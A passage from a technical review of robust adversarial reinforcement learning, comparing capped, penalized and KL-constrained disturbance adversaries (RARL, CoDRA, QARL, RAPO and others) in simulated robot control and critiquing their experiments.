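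The amount of data the bound requires also grows with the size of the function class. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $\ln|\mathcal F|\approx2.2\times10^7$. In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=10$, the bound then requires about $1.7\times10^{16}$ transitions. Networks often need far less data than such counts suggest, but these theorems do not explain why.

More data cannot remove the approximation error $\epsilon_c$, which the bound multiplies by about 4,900 at $\lambda=10$ and by about 4 million at $\lambda=1$. Even at $\lambda=10$, the bound therefore allows an approximation error of 0.001 to cause an error of about half the range of the values. The actual error may be much smaller.

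Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet, since logs from a competent robot contain few falls. The network then has to extrapolate the value of a fall, and the entropic risk value is much more sensitive to errors in that estimate than the mean is. The adversary shifts probability toward states with low estimated value, so if the network overestimates the value of a bad state, the adversary gives that state too little weight and the policy seems safer than it is.

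## Simulation experiments that penalize the size of the disturbance force

The evidence about deep networks with continuous actions comes from experiments. Many of them train a second neural network to apply a disturbance force to the robot, and either cap the force or penalize it. A penalty on the squared force equals a KL penalty when the simulator's noise is Gaussian. But the physics simulators below are mostly deterministic, so their results are evidence about force penalties and support KL penalties only by analogy.

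### RARL: an adversary with a capped force

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the capped method that later work uses as its baseline. It treats simulator errors as missing forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points that opposes the motion.

Training alternates between the two networks. The controller improves for several updates while the adversary stays fixed, and then the adversary trains against the fixed controller. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, and its only constraint is a cap on the force it can apply.

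Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated robots and trained 50 policies for each, with different random seeds. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. With no disturbance at test time, RARL had the higher average reward on four robots, and the two methods tied on the fifth, which had the easy task of balancing a pole. The best RARL policy beat the best baseline policy by 7 percent on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and by 8 percent on a walking robot, but was about 1 percent worse than the best baseline policy on a swimmer and a hopper.

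The gains on the runner and the walker suggest that ordinary training had not found the best policy. RARL also did better when the test changed the robots' mass or friction, and when a new adversary trained against the finished policy. The last test favors RARL somewhat, because its policies had already trained against similar adversaries.

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from completing the task. They do not report results for a range of caps on the force, so their experiments do not show how carefully a designer must choose the cap.

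### A capped adversary pushes as hard as it can

The last step of the path example shows how capping the adversary's push differs from penalizing it. After a correction $u$ and a push $m$ at distance $x$ from the middle, the remaining cost is $u^2+(x+u+m)^2$. It is convex in $m$, so an adversary with a cap does the most damage at full force. An adversary penalized by $\lambda m^2/2$ pushes in proportion to the deviation left after the correction. The table gives the robot's best correction and the adversary's response for a cap of 1 and for $\lambda=4$.

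| Distance from the middle | Cap: share corrected | Cap: push | Charge: share corrected | Charge: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 67% | 1 | 67% | 1 |
| 10 | 55% | 1 | 67% | 3.33 |

The two adversaries apply the same force at a distance of 3 from the middle. Closer in, the capped adversary still uses its full force, and the robot cancels its whole deviation instead of two thirds of it. Farther out, the penalized adversary pushes harder than the cap would allow. A cap therefore suits a disturbance with a known maximum, such as a rated wind speed. With a penalty, the adversary pushes less when the robot is already well balanced, but its force has no fixed limit.

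Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, report that an adversary pushing at full force in a driving simulator caused three problems. Some controllers became too cautious, and others failed early in training and never recovered. Controllers also overfitted to the constant maximum disturbance and did badly against other disturbances.

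*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* finds that RARL's greedy alternation can easily destabilize even linear systems with quadratic costs. On the path at $\lambda=8$, for example, if the adversary trains to completion against a half-trained controller, its pushes grow without limit.

### A bonus for staying below the limit

Ma and colleagues kept the cap on the force and gave the adversary a reason to stay below it. The adversary disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 percent of their maximum values. For each of the two disturbances $d$, its reward included a bonus:

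$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -r_{\text{driver}} + \sum_{d} r_a\,\mathbf{1}\big[|d|<d_{\max}\big].$$

They set $r_a=3$, and $r_a=0$ gives the ordinary zero-sum game. They call the version with the bonus semi-competitive.

The bonus is a step function, so a tiny disturbance gets the same bonus as one just below the limit. The bonus still discourages large disturbances because the adversary draws each disturbance from a normal distribution, and a mean closer to the limit makes exceeding it more likely. Suppose the bonus is 3, the limit is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. An adversary with a mean disturbance of 0.5 stays below the limit 95 percent of the time and gets an average bonus of 2.86. With a mean of 1, it stays below the limit half the time and averages 1.5.

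Ma and colleagues expect this adversary to adapt to the driver. A beginner fails under both weak and strong disturbances, so the adversary gains little from strong ones and does better by keeping the bonus. As the driver improves, only strong disturbances still cause failures, and giving up the bonus becomes worthwhile. On the path, by contrast, a penalized adversary is most destructive early in training, because the quadratic loss keeps growing with the force, whereas a car can leave the road only once per episode. Whether a fixed penalty protects a beginner therefore depends on whether the task limits the loss from a failure.

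In the experiment, the car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. Ma and colleagues trained five networks. One trained without an adversary, and the other four used either RARL or neural fictitious self-play, each with and without the bonus. In neural fictitious self-play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past policies.

The network that combined self-play with the bonus had no collisions when a new adversary trained against it, and its reward stayed near 400. The network trained without an adversary started with a high reward but deteriorated quickly as the new adversary improved. RARL networks received about as little reward as that baseline, although the bonus reduced their failures. In two further tests, Ma and colleagues limited how fast the steering could turn and changed the distance between the axles. Most of the adversarial methods were no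 better than the baseline in these tests, and some were less safe. Only self-play with the bonus was safer than the baseline, though its reward was slightly lower.

This design nearly isolates the effect of a penalty, because the networks, the cap and the training method stay the same while $r_a$ changes. But with only one network per combination, a difference could be due to a lucky or unlucky training run. Ma and colleagues also chose $r_a=3$ after trying several values, but kept the cap at 20 percent. A smaller cap might have helped the zero-sum adversary as much as the bonus did.

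### A limit on damage relative to force

Another approach restrains the adversary according to how much harm each unit of force does. It builds on H-infinity control, which bounds the total error by $\kappa^2$ times the total disturbance. *$H_\infty$ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trained a disturber to maximize the cost minus a penalty proportional to the size of its disturbance, and added a stability constraint to the controller's training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) constrained both the controller and the adversary. They were concerned that knocking over an unstable system, such as a double pendulum, is much easier to learn than balancing it, so the adversary improves faster than the controller.

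Their constraint uses a function $F$ of the state that acts like stored energy. At every step it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(\kappa^2\|w\|-\|r\|\big),$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $r$ is the signal to keep small. Summing over an episode cancels all the intermediate values of $F$. If $F$ is never negative, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\|r_t\|\Big]\ \le\ \kappa^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\|w_t\|\Big]+2F(s_0).$$

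A limit on each step therefore limits the total error relative to the total force. During training, Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of

$$F(s')-F(s)+\tfrac12\big(\|r\|-\kappa^2\|w\|\big)$$

from both players' objectives. The force has the opposite sign here from a penalty: with everything else equal, a larger push improves the adversary's objective. The adversary instead pays for raising $F$ by more than its force justifies.

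The guarantee does not fully apply to the algorithm. The theorem requires a non-negative $F$ that stays within fixed multiples of $r$, but the algorithm fits $F$ to an estimate of how much better an action is than average, which is often negative. The signal $r$ is also the reward, and keeping it small makes sense when it measures an error but not when a robot earns it by running fast.

The method did well in tests. Zhai and colleagues trained with seven random seeds and measured success rates over 100 combinations of masses. The baseline without an adversary was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm.

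| Task | PPO, no adversary | RARL | Dissipation constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59.2% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Double pendulum | 36.3% | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7% | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| Hopper | 14.6% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

They also report that stronger adversaries hurt ordinary adversarial training and that the constraint reduced this problem. Their controller transferred directly from simulation to a real quadcopter, where it outperformed a conventional controller. We cannot tell from the comparison with RARL how much of the gain comes from restraining the adversary, because the constraint also changes the controller's objective.

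### A quadratic charge with an adaptive weight

Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient (RDPG; Lee and Lee, 2025) penalizes the adversary by $\eta^2\|w\|^2$ for applying a disturbance force $w$, and adjusts $\eta$ until the penalized cost is about zero. The agent and the adversary both take gradient steps on a shared estimate of this cost. The version with deep networks trains two such estimates and uses the larger one to compute targets, which guards against underestimating the cost.

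In the quadrotor task, the cost adds up errors in position, velocity and angle, and includes a fixed negative amount at every step to encourage the quadrotor to stay in the air. In episodes of fixed length, this amount would not affect the optimal policy at a fixed $\eta$. With the adaptive rule and its target of zero, however, the designer's choice of this amount affects the strength of the adversary. A more negative amount lowers the penalized cost, so the rule lowers $\eta$ and the adversary pushes harder.

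Lee and Lee trained a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to follow a moving target while the adversary applied forces along three axes. The four baselines trained without an adversary, in random wind of at most 5 meters per second, because none had learned a reasonable policy in severe disturbances. The tests used random horizontal wind on three flight paths, with 500 episodes per condition. The table shows results for the first path and the strongest baseline on it, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Lower costs are better.

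| Maximum wind (m/s) | Cost: RDPG | Cost: DDPG | Position error: RDPG | Position error: DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −9.20 | −7.63 | 0.17 m | 0.13 m |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.41 | 0.18 m | 0.16 m |
| 15 | −8.49 | −5.95 | 0.22 m | 0.23 m |
| 20 | −5.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 m | 0.37 m |

RDPG had the lowest cost on every path at every wind speed, although DDPG stayed closer to the target in light wind. Lee and Lee think that DDPG tilted and oscillated more, which raised its cost and made it vulnerable to strong wind. RDPG's position error was 4 centimeters larger than DDPG's in the lightest wind and 15 centimeters smaller in the strongest, which is the usual trade-off between nominal performance and robustness.

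These tests compare a trained adversary with mild random wind. They do not include a capped adversary, so they cannot show that the penalty caused the improvement. The baselines were also tested in wind up to four times as strong as any they were trained in. The reported spread measures variation across episodes but not across training seeds.

### CoDRA: a ratio in place of a weight

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, removed the weight altogether. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), has the controller minimize and the adversary maximize

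$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Two networks estimate $J_1$ and $J_2$. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary then moves its parameters $\phi$ in the direction

$$\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}=\frac{1}{J_1}\Big(\nabla_\phi J_1-\frac{J_1}{J_2}\nabla_\phi J_2\Big).$$

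The expression in parentheses is the gradient for an explicit quadratic penalty with weight $\eta^2=J_1/J_2$, so CoDRA is a penalized method whose weight changes at every update. RDPG adjusts its weight gradually toward the same ratio, while CoDRA uses the current estimate of the ratio immediately. RDPG's target is the same because its penalized cost $J_1-\eta^2J_2$ is zero exactly when $\eta^2=J_1/J_2$. The logarithm requires positive costs, so a cost like the quadrotor's cannot be used unless the designer adds a constant, which changes the ratio and therefore the adversary's incentives.

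The adversary can also keep raising the ratio of cost to squared disturbance by pushing less. On the path, the ordinary policy costs 1.62 per step without a push, and a constant push of $f$ adds $3.62f^2$. The ratio is then $3.62+1.62/f^2$, which is 5.2 for a push of 1 and 10.1 for a push of 0.5. Lee and Lee's quadrotor tests show the same pattern. On the first path, RDPG's measured ratio was 247 in the lightest wind and 59 at 15 meters per second.

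Failures change this incentive. Suppose a push of 2 or more also knocks the robot over and adds 50 to the cost. The ratio is then 4.0 just below a push of 2, 16.5 at 2 and 9.4 at 3. An adversary that starts with strong pushes would reduce them to the smallest push that causes a fall, which makes it a useful opponent for a controller that has to avoid falling. In a task without such failures, the adversary's pushes might shrink to nothing, apart from the random noise that CoDRA adds to its actions for exploration.

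Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two tasks in which a motor moves a cart to balance one pole (the single pendulum) or a chain of two poles (the double pendulum). Episodes always ran for their full length on the single pendulum, but a fall on the double pendulum ended the episode and added 10 to the cost. CoDRA and RARL had the same force caps, 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double. Every method trained for 100,000 steps with each of 20 random seeds.

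At test time Lee and Lee removed the adversaries, then applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The table compares CoDRA with the baseline that had the lowest average cost in each test. The "random force" baseline trained with random pushes instead of an adversary. The $t$ statistic is the difference in average cost divided by its standard error, and negative values favor CoDRA. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 5 percent level, before any correction for the number of tests.

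| Task and test force | CoDRA | Lowest-cost baseline | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) | −4.1 |
| Double pendulum, 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) | −5.9 |
| Double pendulum, 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) | −6.8 |
| Double pendulum, 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) | −2.1 |
| Single pendulum, 0 | 1.91 | 0.59 (RARL) | +1.5 |
| Single pendulum, 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (RARL) | +0.9 |

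On the double pendulum, CoDRA clearly outperformed the main baselines up to a force of 4, at which it fell in 8 percent of episodes and they fell in 54 to 100 percent. At a force of 6, outside the training range, CoDRA fell in 78 percent and its lead over RARL was marginal. On the single pendulum, RARL had the lower average cost both with no force and at a force of 6, but neither difference is significant. CoDRA's nominal cost there had a standard deviation of 3.92 across seeds, about twice its mean. Since the cost cannot be negative, a few of the 20 runs must have had much higher costs than the rest.

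The results with changed masses were also mixed. On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a baseline whose adversary sometimes replaced the controller's action. Averaged over all nine combinations, CoDRA's lead over training with random forces was not significant. On the single pendulum, training with random masses gave the lowest worst-case cost, 11.78 against CoDRA's 16.67.

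Part of the double-pendulum result may reflect better learning rather than robustness. Even with no disturbance at test time, ordinary DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's. A policy that was optimal without disturbances would have had a cost no higher than CoDRA's in that test, so DDPG was far from optimal after 100,000 steps. The difference between RARL's and CoDRA's costs at a force of 4 could also be partly due to CoDRA learning to balance the pendulum sooner.

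Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most harm, but they leave open why the benefit is concentrated in the task that ends with a fall. Another possible reason is that the ratio favors the smallest push that causes a fall. If so, the adversary's force on the single pendulum should shrink toward zero during training, and a plot of that force would help to check this.

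The comparison with RARL does not isolate the effect of the ratio, because CoDRA updated both players at every step while RARL alternated between them in blocks of 10 episodes. Lee and Lee did not test CoDRA against RDPG or an explicit quadratic penalty with a tuned weight. At most, these results show that the whole method beat RARL at one cap on one of two tasks. CoDRA still uses a cap, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the ratio alone could restrain an adversary.

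A constant force is also an easier test than an adversary that chooses when to push. Pinto and colleagues found that their pendulum adversary pushed a tilted pole farther in the direction of the tilt. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further to prevent a fall. *Taming the Adversary* does not test its policies against a learned adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) does, training new adversaries against each finished policy with 10 random seeds. There, RARL was relatively robust to random noise on the actions, while a method that trained against a group of adversaries did better against a learned one. A method's rank can therefore depend on the kind of disturbance tested.

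### No direct comparison of a tuned cap and a tuned penalty

None of these experiments compares a well-chosen cap with a well-chosen penalty using the same algorithm. Ma and colleagues come closest, but they add a bonus to an untuned cap and train one network per condition.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the rule that sets the adversary's strength, but their adversary disturbs the robot's observations instead of applying a force. They fine-tuned HalfCheetah policies against the same attack at fixed, random or adaptive strength. The adaptive rule estimates how much return the robot could still earn from each state. It is meant to select the strongest attack that preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the nominal return and the return under the worst attack.

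Policies trained at a fixed strength did well only near that strength. Training with random strengths made policies robust to a wider range, and the adaptive rule with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both, with and without attacks. This supports letting the adversary's strength depend on the state, as a penalty does. But $\alpha$ is not a penalty weight, each setting had only three seeds, and the result might not carry over to disturbance forces.

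A direct comparison of capped and penalized disturbance forces would use the same networks and update schedule for both adversaries, try equal numbers of caps and penalty weights, and score every policy against newly trained adversaries. Five caps, five weights and 20 seeds would require 200 training runs. On Lee and Lee's pendulums, those runs would take 20 million simulator steps, not counting the test adversaries. By comparison, Schott and colleagues used 30 million steps to fine-tune a single agent.

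## Simulation experiments that restrain the adversary's probability distribution

A KL penalty or budget limits how far the adversary's probabilities can move from a reference distribution, whereas a penalty on force limits how hard the adversary pushes. The effect of a KL penalty or budget therefore depends on the reference. The proofs used the nominal dynamics as the reference. Experimenters have also used uniformly random forces, a model of sensor errors, a collection of simulators, and the predictions of a learned model.

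### An entropy bonus that keeps the adversary near random play

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start from RARL, in which a second network applies a capped force, and reward both players for acting randomly. The controller $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$, a distribution over forces, play the game

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\ J(\pi,\nu)+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathcal H(\nu),$$

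where $J$ is the controller's return, $\mathcal H$ is entropy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights called temperatures. The adversary's best reply gives each force $w$ a probability density proportional to $e^{-Q(s,w)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,w)$ is the return that follows that force. At a high $\alpha$ the adversary pushes at random, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it always applies the worst force. The method's name, Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), comes from quantal response equilibrium, a solution concept for games whose players sometimes choose inferior actions.

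Like an entropy bonus on a policy, the adversary's bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty toward uniform play. If $u$ is the uniform distribution over the permitted forces, the one-step formula applies with $u$ in place of the nominal dynamics:

$$\min_\nu\big\{\mathbb E_\nu[Q]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,u)\big\}=-\alpha\ln\mathbb E_u\big[e^{-Q/\alpha}\big].$$

Suppose the simulator has no wind, and the adversary can leave the robot alone, push it toward a wall, or push it toward the edge, which makes it fall. A successful crossing is worth 10 and a fall 0. At $\alpha=5$, the adversary pushes toward the edge 79 percent of the time, and the crossing is worth 4.30. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the probability of each choice approaches one third, and the crossing's worth approaches 6.67. A KL penalty toward the nominal dynamics would keep the crossing's worth at 10 for every $\lambda$,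 because a fall has probability zero in the windless simulator. With the weakest QARL adversary, the robot therefore trains with random pushes, whereas the weakest adversary in the penalized robust MDP leaves the simulator unchanged.

QARL lowers the temperature $\alpha$ during training by drawing it from a gamma distribution and moving that distribution toward one concentrated near zero. At each update, the expected return must stay above a threshold, and the new distribution must stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from the old one. This KL limit only controls how fast the curriculum changes and does not restrain the adversary's forces. On a hopping robot, the temperature fell while the return was above the threshold of 5 and rose or stayed level when the return was below it.

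The temperature distribution starts with a mean of 0.05 and has a target mean of 0.001. At 0.05, a force that lowers the return by 0.5 is about 22,000 times as likely as one that has no effect. So the adversary may have been far from random in some states from the start, although Reddi and colleagues describe it as completely irrational at that stage. By the end, the cap on force is almost the only restraint on the adversary. QARL therefore tests a KL penalty as an aid to training, not as a way to choose the final level of robustness.

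Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with five other methods on 15 simulated control problems, with 10 random seeds. The controllers all learned with versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum entropy algorithm that also served as the baseline without an adversary. MixedNE-LD adds noise to RARL's gradients to escape poor solutions. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises the cap on the disturbance on a fixed schedule. Force Curriculum raises the cap using the automatic schedule that QARL uses to lower the temperature.

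| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robustness here means performance without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change. The meaning of the performance column is less clear, because the paper first describes tests against a new adversary trained on the finished controller but then says that the baselines lose nominal performance. The averages also combine tasks with very different returns, and a task on which SAC does badly can dominate a percentage gain.

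The result for Force Curriculum is the most informative because the method shares QARL's learning algorithm and automatic schedule and works up to the same maximum force. The large gap between the two suggests that gradually removing the adversary's randomness trains a better controller than gradually increasing its force. However, both methods used a fixed maximum force for each task, and a smaller maximum might have suited Force Curriculum better. Reddi and colleagues report that larger forces made the controller collapse on sensitive tasks. Their maximums ranged from 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum to 600 for a four-legged robot in a maze.

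In the maze, the adversary could blow wind across part of the route. RARL's controller settled on a poor policy, while QARL's learned to anchor one leg to the ground and advance with the others. QARL's controller still coped with wind four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum was the only other method that reached the goal, and it did so only sometimes.

Reddi and colleagues also varied the limit on how far the temperature distribution could move per update. Intermediate limits worked best on the three problems they tested. With a tight limit, training ended before the adversary became rational, and with a loose one, the adversary changed too abruptly for the controller to adapt. The experiment varied how fast the penalty disappears, so it does not show which constant penalty weight works best.

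### A penalty on false observations

The penalty in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), by Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, is closer in form to the penalized robust MDP, but their adversary changes what the agent sees, not how the environment responds. For each true state $s$, it draws a false observation $\tilde s$ from a distribution $\nu(\tilde s\mid s)$ to minimize

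$$J(\nu,\pi)+\alpha_{\text{ent}}\,\mathcal H(\pi\circ\nu)+\alpha_{\text{attk}}\,D_f(\nu\,\|\,p).$$

The prior $p(\tilde s\mid s)$ describes the sensor errors that the designer considers plausible, and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the agent's behavior when it acts on the false observations. The weight $\alpha_{\text{attk}}$ corresponds to $\lambda$. As with a KL penalty on the dynamics, the adversary cannot produce an observation that has zero probability under the prior.

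Suppose a sensor on the ledge is correct 90 percent of the time and otherwise overstates the room left, which makes the robot step off. With a KL penalty of 5 per nat, the adversary raises the chance of a false reading from 10 to 45 percent, the same tilt as for a gust. The robot can protect itself from false readings by relying less on the sensor and keeping farther from the edge, but it can't protect itself from a gust by ignoring the wind. A policy that copes with false readings may still be unprepared for a heavier load that the sensors report correctly.

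Training with this adversary also needs less data. Alternating between two learning players normally requires extra runs in the environment for each, but Nakanishi and colleagues avoid these by using a symmetry between how the agent and the adversary evaluate policies. The same idea might help with an adversary that changes the dynamics, although training on false observations doesn't show that an agent is robust to such changes.

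### RAPO: a KL budget with a learned temperature

The KL adversary in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* does change the dynamics. The method, RAPO, starts from a budget $\varepsilon$ on the divergence at each state and action. As the dual of the budget showed, the matching penalty weight then varies from state to state. RAPO works with its inverse, $\eta=1/\lambda$, and repeats five steps:

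1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw $m$ next states from a collection of $K$ simulators with different physical parameters, and estimate the value of each.
3. Predict $\eta$ with a network called AdvNet, then adjust the prediction by bisection until the tilted distribution over the $m$ next states has a divergence of $\varepsilon$.
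4. Use the resulting robust value of the next state as the target for updating the policy and value function with PPO.
5. Give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly, subject to a second KL budget $\kappa$.

RAPO needs a collection of simulators because each one is deterministic. A single simulator gives only one possible next state, so a KL adversary has nothing to reweight. When RAPO draws from several simulators, uncertainty about the robot's mass becomes randomness in the next state.

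The last step, Boltzmann reweighting, is exponential tilting applied to whole simulators. Suppose four equally weighted simulators have average values of 9, 9, 8 and 4. With a budget of about 0.10 nats, their weights become 17, 17, 21 and 46 percent. RAPO computes these averages from the estimated value of the next state after a single step, and a slightly heavier leg may hardly change that state. Because a budget's effect does not depend on the scale of the values, shrinking the differences to thousandths would not change the weights, whereas a constant penalty would then leave them almost equal. The budget can therefore also amplify noise in the value estimates. Kim and Sreenath use moving averages to reduce this noise.

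The paper also presents the two budgets as a split of one joint budget, since the divergences over simulators and trajectories add up by the chain rule. But a joint budget has only one multiplier, so it would give both tilts the same temperature. RAPO's two temperatures correspond to two separate budgets.

#### A missing term in the detailed algorithm

The dual of the budget-constrained problem subtracts $\lambda\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon/\eta$, from the entropic risk value. RAPO's short algorithm includes this term, but the detailed version in the appendix omits it. Without the term, the target is a penalized value whose penalty weight varies by state. At the original fork, with a budget of 0.073 nats, the ledge is worth 6.91 with the term and 7.57 without it. The sheltered path is worth 7.29, so omitting the term changes the preferred route from the sheltered path to the ledge.

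The term also makes the robust value less sensitive to errors in AdvNet's prediction. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error changes the value only in proportion to its square, because the dual is flat at its maximum, but this holds only if the target includes the term. For the gamble on 10 or 0 with a budget of 0.408 nats, using $\lambda=4$ instead of 5 lowers the value by 0.12 with the term and by 0.53 without it.

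AdvNet may not be necessary in principle. If the bisection always brings the divergence to exactly $\varepsilon$, the budget alone determines the temperature, so AdvNet's prediction cannot affect the target. It could still help by giving a search with few iterations a better starting point.

#### Changed bodies and the ablations

Kim and Sreenath trained policies for four simulated robots and tested them with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Scales from 0.8 to 1.2 were within the training range. The baselines were PPO, PPO with domain randomization (which draws the simulator's parameters at random), RARL, and EPOpt (which trains on the worst outcomes from a collection of simulators). Across five seeds, RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's within the training range and were the most stable outside it. The friction tests are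 less informative than the others because raising friction above its nominal value made no difference.

In ablations on a two-legged walker, weighting the simulators equally made little difference for scales between 0.9 and 1.1 but lowered returns outside that range. Removing both AdvNet and the reweighting, which leaves ordinary PPO on a random mix of simulators, caused the steepest drop.

The variant without AdvNet also did worse, but this result is hard to interpret because the main text and appendix seem to describe different variants. In the main text, the variant still tilts the next states and finds $\eta$ by a search that stops after a limited number of iterations. An exact search would do at least as well as a learned approximation, so the comparison measures the error from stopping early. In the appendix, the variant seems to search only for the simulators' weights, with no tilt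 on next states. The ablation therefore cannot show that a learned temperature is better than a constant one.

Kim and Sreenath also tested RAPO with different numbers of simulators. On the four-legged Ant robot, normalized return rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16, then stayed about the same with 32. They did not vary $\varepsilon$ or $\kappa$ or report the values they used, although they describe $\varepsilon$ as the knob that trades nominal performance for robustness. Their theoretical limit on the loss of value is

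$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$ this gives 18, although the values themselves range only from 0 to 10. The formula cannot replace a sweep over $\varepsilon$.

#### Carrying a load on a cable

In the hardest task, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable, and random forces and torques from a range twice as large as in training.

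| Method | Error within training range | Error outside training range | Crashes outside training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's error rose by 1.8 cm outside the training range, compared with 6.8 cm for both RARL and domain randomization. The errors include only successful episodes, which favors methods that crash in the most difficult ones. RAPO's advantage in accuracy may therefore be larger than the table shows.

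The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but that number can't produce rates of 12 or 16 percent, since each episode counts for 5 percentage points. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The difference from RARL would be barely significant, and the difference from domain randomization could easily be chance.

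These results support combining a KL budget with a varied collection of simulators. No experiment uses a constant penalty weight, although the appendix derives the entropic risk value that it would give. A direct test would keep the simulators and PPO, replace the learned $\eta$ with a constant, drop the $\varepsilon/\eta$ term, and repeat the training for several constants. This would show whether the policy benefits from a temperature that adapts to each state or mainly from exponential tilting.

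### Exponential utility with no adversary

With a constant KL penalty and undiscounted rewards, a deterministic policy can train without an adversary network by maximizing the entropic risk value of its return in the training simulator. However, the exponential $e^{-R/\lambda}$ in this value can underflow. If the return $R$ is 200 and $\lambda=1$, the exponential is about $10^{-87}$, while the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$.

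In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) demonstrated this problem on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They trained networks to predict the exponentiated value directly, using two risk-averse settings ($\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=10$) and their risk-seeking counterparts. The predictions and gradients were almost zero in the risk-averse settings and enormous in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy.

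Their method, rsEAC, trains a network to predict the logarithm of the exponentiated value. Let $x$ be the prediction and $y$ the logarithm of the target. The gradient of the squared error then contains the factor

$$e^x(e^x-e^y)=e^{x+\max(x,y)}f(x,y),$$

where $f$ always lies between −1 and 1. Only the exponential in front can overflow or vanish, so rsEAC subtracts a constant from its exponent and clips the result. With these changes, all four CartPole settings led to optimal policies. The clipping could have a cost, however. For a risk-averse agent, bad outcomes have the largest exponentiated targets, so clipping may weaken the part of the data on which the entropic risk depends most.

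Granados and Pacheco derive their method for an undiscounted total, but the practical algorithm adds a discount factor for stability. Written with the entropic risk value $\rho_\lambda$, its backup is

$$r+\rho_\lambda[\gamma V(s')]=r+\gamma\,\rho_{\lambda/\gamma}[V(s')].$$

This is the nested objective with a penalty weight of $\lambda/\gamma$, so the agent's caution does not fade during the episode.

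The experiments also illustrate that this approach depends on randomness in the simulator. CartPole's transitions are deterministic, and Granados and Pacheco note that the learned values came close to those of DQN, an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm. Because the adversary has no randomness to tilt, training in that simulator would not prepare a policy for a longer pole at any $\lambda$. The designer has to add noise or draw from several simulators, as RAPO does, and the choice of noise then determines which changes the policy is trained to handle.

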